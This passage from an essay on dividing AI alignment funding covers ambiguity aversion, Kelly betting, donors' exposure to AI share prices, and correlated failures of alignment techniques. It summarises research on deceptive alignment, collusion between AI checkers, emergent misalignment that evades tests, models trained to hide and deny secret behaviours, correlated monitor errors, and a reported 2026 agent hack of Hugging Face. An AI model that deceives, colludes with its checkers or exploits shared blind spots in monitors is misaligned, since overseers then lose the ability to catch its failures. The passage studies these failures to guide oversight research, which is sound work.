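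When the result arrives, the funder updates every value of q in the range. A result pointing to G changes the range to 0.39–0.86, and one pointing to H changes it to 0.22–0.73. Both ranges include 3/7, so the funder now prefers to give A 29% whatever the result, which makes the experiment useless.

Al-Najjar and Weinstein (2008), in *The Subjective Approach to Ambiguity*, argue that problems of this kind show Ellsberg's choices to be mistakes. In one of their examples, a person wins $100 if a ball drawn from the 90-ball urn is yellow. Otherwise they learn that it is not yellow, and then bet on red or black for the same prize. Beforehand, the best plan is to bet on black, since "black or yellow" has a known two-thirds chance. But after learning that the ball is not yellow, they switch to red, because red has at least a one-third chance and black might have none. This leaves them with "red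 or yellow", whose chance might be as low as one-third.

Someone who foresees the switch would rather bet without finding out whether the ball is yellow, and under the maxmin rule would pay up to about $33 to avoid this free information. Someone who does not foresee it can do even worse, for example by paying a small fee to keep a choice open and then choosing an option that was available for free. Al-Najjar and Weinstein find it especially strange to refuse the information, because ambiguity is supposed to reflect a lack of reliable information, which ought to make information more valuable.

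In a reply, Siniscalchi, in *Two out of three ain't bad*, argues that an ambiguity-averse person has to give something up, and that doing so is not irrational. Nobody can combine all of the following:

- complete freedom in their attitude to ambiguity;
- dynamic consistency, which means carrying out the plan that looked best at the start;
- consequentialism, which means deciding only on the basis of what can still happen.

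According to Siniscalchi, the person who refuses to learn about the yellow ball still values information but values commitment more. If they could bind themselves to bet on black, they would have no reason to refuse. A funder can sometimes make such a commitment by announcing in advance how each possible result will change the budget, which would make the 56% plan workable.

Al-Najjar and Weinstein respond to this kind of defence by arguing that commitment makes sense against an opponent or an addiction, but that people are free to change how they think about uncertainty. This seems persuasive, because a funder who needs a contract to avoid ignoring useful evidence has some reason to doubt the rule that leads them to ignore it.

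The alternatives also have drawbacks. Eran Hanany and Peter Klibanoff preserve dynamic consistency by having people discard any beliefs that would overturn the original plan. Al-Najjar and Weinstein object that this makes people respond to sunk costs. Suppose yellow pays out only if the person has paid a fee at the start. After learning that the ball is not yellow, they bet on black if they paid the fee and on red if they didn't, even though their information and available bets are the same in both cases. Siniscalchi shares some of their misgivings about this approach.

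Larry Epstein and Martin Schneider's approach, the most popular in applications, allows only sets of beliefs that do not produce such conflicts. In the experiment above, the funder would have to add beliefs to the set until the 56% plan no longer looked attractive. The funder would then be consistent, but would still give A 29% whatever the result.

### Where the set of beliefs comes from

The jump from 29% to 100% in the hedging case occurs when one end of the range passes 3/7. In the correlated case, raising the lower bound from 0.33 to 0.34 moves the whole budget from B to A, but no evidence about alignment could be precise enough to justify choosing one bound over the other. The rest of the range often has no effect. For example, a hedging funder who has narrowed q to between 0.42 and 0.44 makes the same split as one who thinks it could be anything from 0 to 1.

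Klibanoff and colleagues add that a wide set of beliefs can reflect either poor information or a cautious temperament, and a person's choices do not reveal which. If the set contains only what the person finds plausible, maxmin requires everyone to be as cautious as possible. The smooth model is meant to solve this by representing beliefs with μ and caution with φ. Epstein claimed in 2010 that some thought experiments like Ellsberg's pose a difficulty for the smooth model. *On the Smooth Ambiguity Model*, a reply from the model's creators, denies this and defends the separation of beliefs from caution.

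Even if the separation works, the funder has to choose both α and the weights. Changing α from 0.1 to 2 moves A's share from 100% to 35% in the hedging case. The weights are no easier to choose. *Model and Predictive Uncertainty* (Denti and Pomatto, 2022) studies a version of the smooth model in which the decision maker believes that data could reveal the true probabilities. That belief is reasonable for an urn, where repeated draws with replacement would eventually reveal the proportions, but nobody can sample repeatedly from worlds G and H.

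But choosing a single probability does not avoid the difficulty. Al-Najjar and Weinstein (2009) accept in *Rejoinder* that the Bayesian approach they defend does not explain what makes a belief reasonable. In the hedging case, a tiny change in q near 3/7 also moves an expected-value funder's whole budget, while a maxmin funder who allowed for an error of 0.1 either way would keep giving A 29%.

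## Kelly-type allocation

The rules so far treat the budget as a single decision. The Kelly rule is meant for a long series of bets in which the winnings from one become the stakes for the next. Like the expected-value rule, it needs a single probability for each outcome, but someone who follows it never risks everything on a bet they could lose. A funder can use the rule only to the extent that research grants resemble such a series.

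### Growth from repeated bets

John Kelly, a physicist at Bell Laboratories, introduced the rule in *A New Interpretation of Information Rate* (1956). Kelly imagined a gambler who hears the results of baseball games over a private wire while bets are still open. If the wire is always right, the gambler should stake everything each time. If it is sometimes wrong, staking everything still gives the highest expected wealth, but the gambler is certain to go broke if the game continues indefinitely.

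Suppose the wire is right with probability 0.6, and a winning bet earns a profit equal to the stake. A gambler who stakes a fraction f of their wealth multiplies it by 1 + f after a win and by 1 − f after a loss. In a long series about 60% of the bets win, so the logarithm of wealth grows each round by about

0.6 ln(1 + f) + 0.4 ln(1 − f).

The Kelly rule is to stake the fraction f of wealth that maximizes the expected logarithmic growth of wealth. For an even-money bet won with probability 0.6, this growth is 0.6 ln(1 + f) + 0.4 ln(1 − f). Raising f increases growth through wins at a rate of 0.6/(1 + f) and reduces it through losses at a rate of 0.4/(1 − f). The two rates are equal at f = 0.2, so the Kelly stake is 20% of wealth. For any even-money bet won with probability p, the Kelly stake is a fraction 2p − 1 of wealth, or nothing if p is below one half.

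The table shows wealth after ten rounds as a multiple of the starting amount. The typical result is six wins and four losses.

| Stake in each round | Expected wealth | Typical wealth |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.22 | 1.16 |
| 20% (Kelly) | 1.48 | 1.22 |
| 40% | 2.16 | 0.98 |
| 100% | 6.19 | 0 |

Staking everything gives by far the highest expected wealth, but all of it comes from the 0.6% chance of winning ten times in a row and finishing with 1,024 times the starting amount. Otherwise, the gambler loses everything. The Kelly stake gives the best typical result, but the gambler still has a 37% chance of finishing with less than they started with.

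Kelly proved that a gambler who uses this stake will, with probability one, eventually get ahead of anyone who always stakes a different fraction, and stay ahead. He used logarithms because each bet multiplies wealth by some factor, and the logarithms of those factors add up, which lets the law of large numbers apply. He did not assume that the gambler values money logarithmically.

### Several bets at once

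When several bets are available in the same round, the gambler maximises the expected logarithm of total wealth, and the stakes depend on the correlation between the bets. With two of the 60% bets, the gambler stakes 19% of wealth on each if they are independent and 13% on each if their correlation is 0.5. If the bets always win or lose together, they are equivalent to one bet, and the gambler stakes 10% on each.

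For small bets, Kelly's rule is the same as Markowitz's rule with λ = 1. If R is the return on the whole set of bets, as a fraction of wealth, then ln(1 + R) is roughly R − R²/2, so its average is close to the expected return minus half the variance. The best stakes are then Σ⁻¹m, where m lists the expected returns and Σ is the covariance matrix. A mean–variance investor has to choose λ, and Kelly's argument, if it applies, implies that λ should be 1.

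A Kelly gambler may also make a bet that loses money on average. Suppose three horses have probabilities of winning of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and a winning $1 bet returns $3 on either of the first two horses and $2 on the third. Under Kelly's formula, the gambler holds back 60% of the money and stakes 30% on the first horse and 10% on the second. A dollar on the second horse returns only 90 cents on average, but it can pay when the first horse loses. Kelly pointed out that a gambler who maximised expected winnings would never make such a bet.

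### Betting in proportion to the probabilities

Now suppose that exactly one agenda will turn out to work, and that the others will then achieve nothing. Agenda i works with probability pᵢ, and would remove aᵢ points of risk if it got the whole budget. A funder who gives it a share wᵢ and maximises the expected logarithm of the result wants the largest value of

Σ pᵢ ln(wᵢaᵢ) = Σ pᵢ ln wᵢ + Σ pᵢ ln aᵢ.

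The shares do not affect the last sum, so the best choice, wᵢ = pᵢ, does not depend on the payoffs. In Kelly's words, "the gambler ignores the posted odds in placing his bets!" If three agendas have probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, they get 50%, 30% and 20% of the budget, even if the third could remove a hundred times as much risk as the others.

This happens because doubling an agenda's payoff adds the same amount, ln 2, to the logarithm whether the agenda has 1% of the budget or 90%. Setting each agenda's budget by the funder's credence in it is optimal only if exactly one agenda pays off in each possible world. Two alignment agendas could both work, or one could do some good in a world that mainly suits another. They could also all fail, in which case the payoff would be zero whatever the split. Since the logarithm of zero is minus infinity, the funder would have to leave that world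 out and divide the money in proportion to the remaining probabilities.

### The two-agenda example with logarithmic value

In the hedging case, a funder who maximises the expected logarithm of the points removed wants the largest value of

q ln(2 + 8x) + (1 − q) ln(6 − 6x),

which is at x = 1.25q − 0.25. At q = 0.5, A gets 37.5%, and the funder removes 5 points in world G and 3.75 in world H. If B achieved nothing in world G, A's share would simply equal q, or 50%. It is lower because B already removes some risk there.

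In the correlated case the same steps give x = 2.5q − 1.5. This is negative at q = 0.5, so A gets nothing.

| q | Share to A, hedging case | Share to A, correlated case |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 12.5% | 0% |
| 0.5 | 37.5% | 0% |
| 0.6 | 50% | 0% |
| 0.8 | 75% | 50% |

The allocation changes steadily with q, without the jump at 3/7 that an expected-value funder makes in the hedging case. A gets the whole budget only if world G is certain, because A alone would remove nothing in world H. A mean–variance funder would also choose the 37.5% split at λ = 1/4.375 ≈ 0.23, where 4.375 points is the expected payoff.

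### Errors in the probabilities

Overestimating the odds can wipe out a Kelly gambler's growth. If the gambler in the baseball example thinks the wire is right 70% of the time but it is right only 60% of the time, they stake 40% of their wealth on each bet, and their typical wealth slowly shrinks. Lillo, Mazzarisi and Tsaknaki (2025) warn in *Tackling estimation risk in Kelly investing using options* that such errors can lead to portfolios far from the best one.

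Betting too little is safer than betting too much. In a continuous-time model, *Objective and subjective entropy measures of portfolio suboptimality* (2026) shows that an investor's lost growth rises with the square of the distance from the Kelly portfolio. Staking half the Kelly amount therefore loses about a quarter of the growth, and staking double loses all of it.

Many practitioners use a fraction of the Kelly stake for this reason. *Extreme risk neutrality isn't always wrong* suggests that 20% to 50% of the Kelly stake suits most people. A research funder would follow this advice by saving part of the budget, which makes sense only if the money will still be useful later.

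### Samuelson's objection

The mathematician Leo Breiman strengthened the case for Kelly's rule in 1961 by proving that it also minimises the time needed to reach a target, in the limit of very large targets. Edward Thorp, another mathematician, applied the rule to blackjack and later to investing. The economist Paul Samuelson thought people were drawing the wrong conclusion from these results. In *The "Fallacy" of Maximizing the Geometric Mean in Long Sequences* (2011), first published in 1971, he accepted that the Kelly investor is virtually certain to end up richer after a long enough series of bets. This does not make the rule best for someone who values wealth differently, however long the series.

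After ten rounds of the baseball bet, the Kelly gambler has a 99.4% chance of being ahead of someone who stakes everything each round. But a person who cares only about expected wealth should stake everything, because the gains in the remaining 0.6% of cases outweigh the losses in all the others. The next table gives the best stake for different ways of valuing wealth w.

| Value of wealth | Best stake in each round |
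|---|---|
| w | 100% |
| √w | 38% |
| ln w | 20% |
| −1/w | 10% |

Each of these people would choose the same stake with ten rounds left as with ten thousand. Someone with the square-root function accepts that their wealth will typically hardly grow, in exchange for a better chance of a fortune. Samuelson's *Why We Should Not Make Mean Log of Wealth Big* (2011), first published in 1979, repeats the point almost entirely in words of one syllable. Samuelson accepts that the Kelly investor will very probably "beat me who acts to meet my own tastes for risk", but sees no reason to give up those tastes.

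*The Importance of Unlikely Events* (Eden, Larry Samuelson and Steiner, 2025) explains these choices over long horizons. An investor with the logarithmic function acts like a Kelly investor. An investor with either of the other two curved functions in the table acts like a Kelly investor who expects an unusual run of luck. In the baseball example, the square-root gambler bets as if 69% of the rounds will be wins, and the −1/w gambler as if 55% will be. The chance of such runs shrinks toward zero as the series gets longer, but their effect on wealth grows fast enough to make up for it.

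Ziemba (2016), in *A response to Professor Paul A. Samuelson's objections*, concedes that Samuelson's points are theoretically correct but defends Kelly's rule as a practical tool. Ziemba also reports a simulation in which the rule sometimes led to heavy losses. Each of 1,000 gamblers started with 1,000 units of money and made 700 favourable bets, with an average profit of 14% of the stake. The median Kelly gambler finished with about 17,000 units, but 13% made no profit, and the unluckiest finished with 18. Gamblers who staked half the Kelly amount had a median of about 8,000 and a minimum of 145.

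The chance to reinvest winnings does not by itself justify the Kelly rule. Baker's *When and why should you use the Kelly criterion?* lists three justifications that people give, one of which is that a person who values money linearly can use today's money to make more tomorrow. But if such a person knows which round is the last, they should stake everything in it, since that gives the highest expected wealth. Each dollar they bring into that round is then worth a constant $1.20 in expectation, so they should stake everything in the round before too, and so on back to the start. With a fixed number of rounds, they need some other reason to hold back, such as an extra dollar being worth less to them when they are rich.

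### How altruists value money

Rich consumers value extra money less because they run out of useful things to buy, but this reason applies less strongly to donors. *On Kelly and altruism* quotes a thread by Sam Bankman-Fried, the founder of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, who said he would bet more than Kelly's rule allows because his utility was "closer to linear". A person has little use for 10,000 cars, but Bankman-Fried planned to give his money away, and preventing malaria deaths alone could absorb $2 billion a year.

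FTX collapsed in 2022, and grantees lost funding they had counted on. The collapse shows that a large donor's ruin can harm a field in ways that a calculation of expected wealth leaves out. It is not a clean test of Bankman-Fried's argument, because a jury later convicted him of fraud.

Paul Christiano's *Risk aversion and investment for altruists* argues that even small donors should consider investment risk, despite the usual argument that their money barely changes the total a cause receives. Most donors hold similar investments, so when one loses 10%, the others probably do too, and the cause has less money overall. Donors should therefore care how fast returns diminish for the cause as a whole. Christiano still thought that logarithmic value was too cautious for most causes, and recommended something like Kelly's rule only to investors who support a rare cause. Brian Tomasik similarly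 recommends that donors be roughly risk-neutral about large charities that can easily expand, and diversify among small new ones.

Suppose that in the two-agenda example other donors already remove k points of risk in each world, and the funder maximises the expected logarithm of the total removed. In the hedging case, A's share becomes 0.375 + k/48, which is 37.5% when k is 0, 58% when k is 10, and 100% when k is 30. A funder who contributes a small part of the total therefore acts as if they were risk-neutral, even with logarithmic value.

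A funder also has to separate the value of money from the value of reducing risk. If research has diminishing returns, a billion-dollar endowment does less than twice as much good as half a billion, which is a reason to invest it cautiously. But if all catastrophes are equally bad, each percentage point of catastrophe risk removed is worth the same. Logarithmic utility might therefore suit decisions about investing the endowment, but it would be wrong for dividing grants between A and B.

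### What compounds in research funding

Kelly said his theory applies only if the gambler can reinvest profits and vary the amount staked on each bet. He also described a gambler whose wife lets him bet one dollar a week but not reinvest his winnings. This gambler should put the whole dollar on the bet with the highest expected value each week, and will almost surely end up ahead of anyone who divides it differently. A grantmaking team with a fixed annual budget is in much the same position, because its successful grants return no money and its failures do not reduce next year's budget.

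An endowment compounds while it stays invested, but Stanford PACS quotes Cari Tuna as saying that she and Dustin Moskovitz, whose endowment is the largest in the field, are approaching a "spend-down rate". Even if the money grows, its impact may not. In *Front-Load Giving Because of Anthropic Donors?* (2025), Jeff Kaufman expected money to go much further before Anthropic employees began donating than a few years later, and leaned towards giving more right away. If impact grows with the square root of funding, doubling the field's funding cuts the value of another dollar by 29%, so a donor who waited through that change would need a 41% return to break even.

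Talent compounds more plausibly, since researchers trained this year can supervise newcomers next year. An agenda that loses all its researchers may have nobody left to rebuild it, much as a ruined gambler has nothing left to bet. This is a reason to keep a few researchers on any agenda that might matter later. Grantmakers are scarce too. *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers* reports that Coefficient Giving closed an open call for proposals so that its staff could spend more time seeking out projects to fill gaps.

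Credibility can also build on itself. Smith (2026), in *Coefficient Giving's CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom*, reports that after a swarm of OpenAI's agents hacked the software platform Hugging Face in July 2026, OpenAI brought in Redwood Research as one of two main outside groups to analyse the breach. Coefficient had helped Redwood get started and gave it $36 million the previous November. Such work probably makes it easier to hire people and gain access to the next investigation.

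Talent and credibility fit Kelly's formula poorly. They do not grow in fixed proportion to the money staked, and a funder cannot move them freely between agendas after each round, since a theorist's training is of limited use in AI control. The final payoff, a lower risk from the transition to powerful AI, does not compound at all, because the transition happens only once and nobody can reinvest the gain.

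### How many rounds may remain

Kelly's guarantee applies over the long run, and alignment funders may not have enough time for it to hold. Coefficient's teams plan for different arrival dates for transformative AI, and forecasts have long varied widely. In April 2022, users of the forecasting site Metaculus expected the first artificial general intelligence in about 22 years, with a one-standard-deviation range of roughly 8 to 59 years. 80,000 Hours now says transformative AI is approaching rapidly and warns that a shortage of grantmakers could delay much of the new money by years.

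In the baseball example, someone who stakes everything has a 22% chance of being ahead of the Kelly gambler after three rounds, but a 0.05% chance after fifteen. For a funder who makes one round of grants a year, avoiding ruin therefore matters much more over fifteen years than over three.

Smaller differences in strategy take far longer to show. After three rounds, the Kelly gambler has a 65% chance of being ahead of someone who stakes half as much. After fifteen rounds the chance is 61%, and it takes about 1,000 rounds to reach 95%. *On the Extensive Number of Plays to Achieve Superior Performance* finds that the long run can be very long for risky investments such as business ventures, but much shorter for low-risk ones. Research grants are closer to business ventures, and many take more than a year to produce a result that could guide the next round.

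### Funders' exposure to AI valuations

Kelly-type reasoning applies more directly to a funder's own investments, where gains do compound. Much of the money for AI safety depends on the value of AI companies. Moskovitz, who finances Coefficient, and Jaan Tallinn, who finances the Survival and Flourishing Fund, both invested early in Anthropic. Stan argues that independent scrutiny of advanced AI "is becoming a derivative of frontier AI valuations".

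Anthropic's first days on the stock market showed how quickly such money can shrink. *'Voluntary, revocable'* (Canelakes, 2026) starts from an estimate that the charitable commitments of the company and its employees were worth about $156 billion at $95 a share. Two trading days later, at $87.64 a share, they were worth about $144 billion. Only part of this would go to AI safety. The co-founders' separate pledge of most of their equity is not legally binding, and its value also moves with the share price.

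Individual shares are a poor place to keep money that a field relies on. *Most donors get risk wrong* cites Hendrik Bessembinder's study of about 26,000 American shares since 1926. Most returned less over their lifetimes than one-month Treasury bills, and the most common outcome was a total loss. A Kelly investor with no special information would put only a small fraction of their money in any one company.

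Whether exposure to AI shares is a hazard or a hedge depends on when safety money is most useful. *When to diversify?* splits the expected good from an investment into the expected return times the expected good per dollar, plus the covariance between the return and the good per dollar, which works like an extra return. If investments have a standard deviation of 30% a year, the good per dollar has one of 14%, and their correlation is 0.3, the covariance adds 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.14, or about 1.3% a year. A correlation of −0.3 subtracts the same amount.

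AI shares are a hedge for a safety donor if their returns covary positively with the value of extra safety funding. *Divest, Disregard, or Double Down?* (Roth Tran, 2019) calls this strategy "mission hedging". A foundation may benefit from investing in a company whose activities it opposes, because it then has more money when the harm is greatest. An AI safety donor could hold AI shares on the theory that they rise when AI advances fast and safety work is urgent. If AI stalls, the shares fall, but the donor needs the money less.

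This hedge can be counterproductive if other donors already hold AI shares. Suppose AI shares are equally likely to turn $1 into $1.60 in a boom or 40 cents in a bust, while cash stays at $1. If the rest of the field's money is all in AI shares, the field has four times as much in a boom as in a bust. If research output grows with the square root of spending, another dollar buys half as much research in a boom as in a bust. A small donor should therefore prefer shares to cash only if a given amount of research is more than twice as valuable in a boom. If half of the field's money is in AI shares and half is in cash, the research has to be only about 1.4 times as valuable.

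A hedge also has to follow AI progress closely, and the evidence that hedges do so is weak. In *Philanthropists probably shouldn't mission hedge AI progress*, Michael Dickens compared semiconductor shares with improvements on AI benchmarks up to 2019 and found a correlation of 0.17, barely higher than the 0.15 for the American stock market as a whole. In most of his calculations, a diversified portfolio bought partly with borrowed money did more good. Dickens lacked a long record of AI companies' share prices, so his figures may understate how well a hedge would work now.

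The choice between Anthropic and other AI companies probably matters less. *Most Anthropic equity that will ever be used for longtermist* argues that Anthropic taking the lead could raise or lower the value of further safety spending, and that its share price is an imperfect sign of whether it leads.

Even a well-chosen hedge is useless if the money arrives too late. Most holders of Anthropic shares cannot sell for up to 180 days after the listing, and the founders may have to wait a year. If AI advanced fast enough in those months to make safety research urgent, their shares could be worth a fortune before they could sell them to fund it.

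## Do alignment agendas succeed and fail together?

In the two-agenda example, the points of risk that A and B remove add up, so a risk-neutral funder can ignore correlation. But if a single success would be enough to prevent a catastrophe, a second success adds nothing, and even a risk-neutral funder has a reason to avoid agendas that succeed together.

### One success or all of them

Suppose two agendas have chances of success p₁ and p₂, and their correlation is ρ. The chance that both succeed is

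p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂)).

If two agendas each have a 30% chance of success, and the correlation between their successes is ρ, the chance that both succeed is 0.09 + 0.21ρ. The chance that at least one succeeds is 0.6 minus that amount, or 0.51 − 0.21ρ.

| Correlation | At least one succeeds | Both succeed |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 51% | 9% |
| 1/3 | 44% | 16% |
| 0.5 | 40.5% | 19.5% |
| 1 | 30% | 30% |

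The average number of successes is 0.6 in every row. Correlation only changes how often they coincide.

Now suppose the funder can replace the second agenda with one that has a 20% chance of success but is independent of the first. The chance that at least one succeeds is then 0.3 + 0.2 − 0.06 = 44%, so the weaker agenda is the better choice if ρ is above one third. In general, a second agenda with a 30% chance of success adds as much as an independent agenda with a 0.3(1 − ρ) chance. If ρ is 0.8, that chance is only 6%.

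But correlation helps when both agendas have to succeed, because each success is useful only if the other also happens. For example, interpretability might find a dangerous goal inside a model, but someone also needs a training method that can remove it. Replacing the second 30% agenda with the independent 20% one would cut the chance of joint success to 6%.

People who favour "defence in depth" usually have independent failures in mind. They picture safety techniques as slices of Swiss cheese, where an accident happens only if the holes in every slice line up. Ten techniques that each fail 10% of the time would all fail together once in ten billion times if their failures were independent, but 10% of the time if they were perfectly correlated. The true figure for alignment is presumably somewhere in between.

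### Seven techniques and seven failure modes

Leonard Dung and Florian Mai tried to narrow this down in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*. They chose seven techniques:

- reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model on people's ratings of its answers;
- reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF), in which an AI model does much of the rating, guided by written principles;
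- weak-to-strong generalisation, in which a weaker supervisor trains a stronger model in the hope that the model will outperform its teacher;
- debate, in which two models argue opposite sides before a human judge;
- representation engineering, which finds patterns in a model's internal activity that correspond to concepts such as honesty, and strengthens or weakens them;
- iterated amplification, in which a person splits a hard task into parts that weaker AIs can do, then trains a stronger AI on the combined result;
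- Scientist AI, a proposed system that would explain and predict but have no goals of its own.

They then asked whether each technique might fail under each of seven conditions. Developers may be unwilling to pay the "safety tax", which is mostly lost performance. AI may become extremely capable, or improve in sudden jumps. Models may learn early in training to fake good behaviour. AI systems meant to check one another may collude. Training on something narrow, such as writing insecure code, may make a model misbehave broadly, which researchers call emergent misalignment. Judging work may be little easier than doing it. Good behaviour in training may not carry over to new situations.

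In the table, "yes" means the technique is prone to the failure. Where the paper's text contradicts its own table, the answer from the text is in brackets.

| Technique | Safety tax | Capability jumps | Early deception | Collusion | Emergent misalignment | Hard evaluation | Bad generalisation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RLHF | no | yes | yes | no | yes | yes | yes |
| RLAIF | no | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes |
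| Weak-to-strong | no | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Debate | unclear | yes | no | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Representation engineering | no | no | yes | no | no | no | yes |
| Iterated amplification | yes | no | no (yes) | no (yes) | no | no | yes |
| Scientist AI | yes | unclear (yes) | no | unclear | no | no | no |

Dung and Mai reached these verdicts by reasoning from the published literature. For example, they judged that RLHF is not prone to collusion because people rate its outputs directly, whereas under RLAIF the model in training and the model that rates it could cooperate. Some verdicts are easier to doubt. They seem optimistic, for instance, in expecting representation engineering to work on arbitrarily capable systems because it finds the circuits behind a behaviour.

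RLHF, RLAIF and weak-to-strong generalisation share five failure modes, and RLAIF and weak-to-strong generalisation have identical rows in the table. All three adjust a model that has already learned most of its abilities from huge amounts of data, and all three depend on someone being able to judge its output. A funder who divided a budget among them would therefore get little diversification.

Scientist AI and iterated amplification look quite different from the other agendas, mainly because they would replace the usual way of building AI. But they look less safe in the paper's text than in its table, because iterated amplification has four failure modes instead of two, and Scientist AI has two instead of one. The text is probably the better guide for early deception, since the paper's discussion names only debate and Scientist AI as exceptions to it.

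Dung and Mai call Scientist AI and iterated amplification promising despite their high safety tax. They also see a potentially large opportunity in combining debate with representation engineering. Debate might expose a deceptive model, while representation engineering is not prone to collusion, emergent misalignment or hard evaluation. In their discussion, they say representation engineering also avoids bad generalisation, but they list this as a weakness in both their table and their text on the technique. Debate has the same weakness. The two techniques therefore share one failure mode, while RLHF and RLAIF share five. Going by the paper's text, of the 21 possible pairs, only representation engineering and Scientist AI share none.

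The two techniques in a pair also have to work in the same system. Representation engineering fits easily into current training methods, but nobody has yet shown that debate or Scientist AI does. If developers can use only one of two techniques, the other is a reserve for when conditions change. Dung and Mai think reserves are worth having, but one helps only if people notice in time that the first technique has failed.

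The analysis is "highly exploratory" by its own description, and it has large gaps. It covers only methods that shape a model through training and design, so it leaves out AI control, and its only example of interpretability is representation engineering. It also assigns no probabilities, so the number of shared failure modes is a poor measure of correlation. Two techniques that share five failure modes, each with a 1% chance of occurring, are less likely to fail together than two that share one with a 20% chance.

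Dung and Mai still recommend that research often favour techniques with unusual failure modes over more reliable ones that fail along with everything else. The arithmetic supports this when one success is enough.

### Measured joint failures

Some researchers have begun to measure shared failures directly. Their experiments test particular tools on current models, which is very different from testing whole agendas on future models.

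*Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) tested three remedies for emergent misalignment: diluting the bad training data with good data, training the model on good data afterwards, and presenting the bad behaviour as acceptable during training. Models given any of these remedies can pass standard tests, but they still misbehaved when a question resembled the bad training data. After training on a mixture with 20% insecure code, GPT-4o gave misaligned answers to less than 0.4% of ordinary questions, but to 22% when the prompt asked for answers formatted as code. A funder who had backed a separate team for each remedy would have seen three apparent successes, all with much the same flaw.

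Results for tools that find hidden behaviour are more mixed. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) trained 56 models to have a secret behaviour and deny it, then gave an AI investigator various tools for discovering it. The investigator succeeded in 35.5% of runs with ordinary chat and 58% with the best tool. Most of the improvement came from models that had learned the behaviour from documents describing it. The gains from the three best tools largely disappeared on the models hardest to audit.

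A tool with a worse average can still be a good addition. Petri, which runs many test conversations automatically, succeeded in only 30.9% of runs overall. But it helped the investigator find a habit of deferring to users in 41 of 64 runs, compared with 17 for ordinary chat. For a behaviour concerning animal welfare, Petri succeeded in 37 runs and chat in 60. Across these two behaviours, each method alone succeeded about 60% of the time. Using both on every model would succeed at least 79% of the time, for roughly twice the work.

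Many oversight agendas use one AI model to check another, but the two models' errors tend to be correlated. *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (Gorbett, Shaham and Jana, 2026) measured how often two models both accept the same false claim, using the formula above with errors in place of successes. Choosing models from different families reduced the correlation of their errors from 0.36 to 0.26, but joint errors fell only from 9.8% to 8.9% of false claims, and rose slightly under a second method of reading the models. Joint errors also depend on each model's own error rate, so a more independent checker that makes more mistakes may be no improvement.

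Gorbett and colleagues also compared models' written answers with probes, simple tools for reading a model's internal activity. Probes cut joint errors from 13.3% to 9.1%, but only because they were more accurate, as their errors were at least as correlated as those of the written answers. This is a reason not to assume that interpretability will catch errors that other oversight misses, although simple probes are a small part of interpretability.

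Adding more checkers of the same kind does not help much. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) found that nine AI judges from seven model families provided only about two votes' worth of independent information. The problem may get worse, since *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) found that models' mistakes become more similar as the models become more capable. *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer* (Yang, 2026) tested safeguards against dangerous actions by AI agents and found that AI judges largely failed together, while a fixed set of rules and an AI judge failed almost independently.

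### Common causes

Agendas can also fail together for reasons outside their own methods. Adoption is probably the clearest example, because no technique makes AI safer unless developers use it. Suppose there is a 60% chance that developers will adopt whatever works, and that if they do, each agenda has an independent 50% chance of success. Each agenda then has a 30% chance overall, as before, and the correlation between any two is 0.29.

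| Agendas funded | Chance of success if adoption is 60% likely | If adoption is 70% likely |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | 35% |
| 2 | 45% | 52.5% |
| 3 | 52.5% | 61.3% |
| 4 | 56.3% | 65.6% |
| Any number | below 60% | below 70% |

The chance of success stays below 60% no matter how many agendas the funder adds. *SAGE* (2026), a framework for AI safeguards, similarly proves that extra layers of protection cannot guarantee a joint failure rate below the probability of a common cause. If the funder has two agendas, raising the chance of adoption by 10 percentage points helps as much as adding a third. If the funder has three, it helps more than twice as much as adding a fourth.

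A funder therefore cannot remove the risk that laboratories ignore safety research by spreading money across agendas, but can work on that risk directly. Making techniques cheaper to use would help, and laws that require them might too. Dung and Mai consider political action central to making developers more willing to pay a safety tax.

Uncertainty about the architecture of future systems is a much better reason to spread money. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) assumes that developers will keep building the most advanced AI within the current paradigm, and that its capabilities will not make large, sudden jumps. These may be reasonable assumptions for a laboratory, but if one of them is wrong, many techniques could fail at once. Adding a second technique that depends on the same assumption offers little protection, which is why Krakovna wanted research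 teams to start from different assumptions.

Uncertainty about timelines is a reason to spread money across agendas, but only up to a point. A funder can prepare for short timelines by funding AI control and for long ones by funding theory, but spreading money this way does not help if very powerful AI arrives before any agenda has produced something useful.

Shared funders link agendas that have nothing else in common. Interpretability, control and theory could all shrink in the same year if Coefficient Giving lost much of its money or its interest in AI safety. Coefficient cannot remove this risk by dividing its grants differently, because every grant depends on the same source. Other donors can reduce it by keeping some money in reserve, provided their wealth does not depend on the same AI companies.

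Shared training is a less visible reason that agendas might fail together. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) describes an experiment in which Knight and Leveson compared programs that people had written independently to do the same task. The programs failed on the same inputs far more often than chance would predict, because people with similar training made similar mistakes on the hard parts of the task. Researchers on different alignment agendas could also make similar mistakes if they all come through the same few fellowships. Funders can respond by supporting people from different backgrounds, even within one agenda.

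AI systems that do alignment research may become another reason agendas succeed or fail together. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute (2026) note in *Automated alignment is harder than you think* that human research is already correlated through shared assumptions, methods and biases. They expect AI agents with the same weights and training data to produce even more correlated work. Someone who treated such results as independent could become badly overconfident about an AI system's safety, even if each result were correct.

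It is not yet clear how much this would narrow the search for ideas. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had groups of AI agents search for ways to reduce problems such as deception. The agents' methods became only slightly less varied as their scores improved, and broader searches were not associated with better scores. But these problems had benchmarks that could quickly show whether a method worked. A narrow search could be much more dangerous for problems without good benchmarks, which are the ones funders worry about most. If several agendas rely on the same AI model for their research, a funder could pay for some of the work to be done with a different one, though switching model families only modestly reduced correlation in the experiments by Gorbett and colleagues.

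### Vaccine development in 2020

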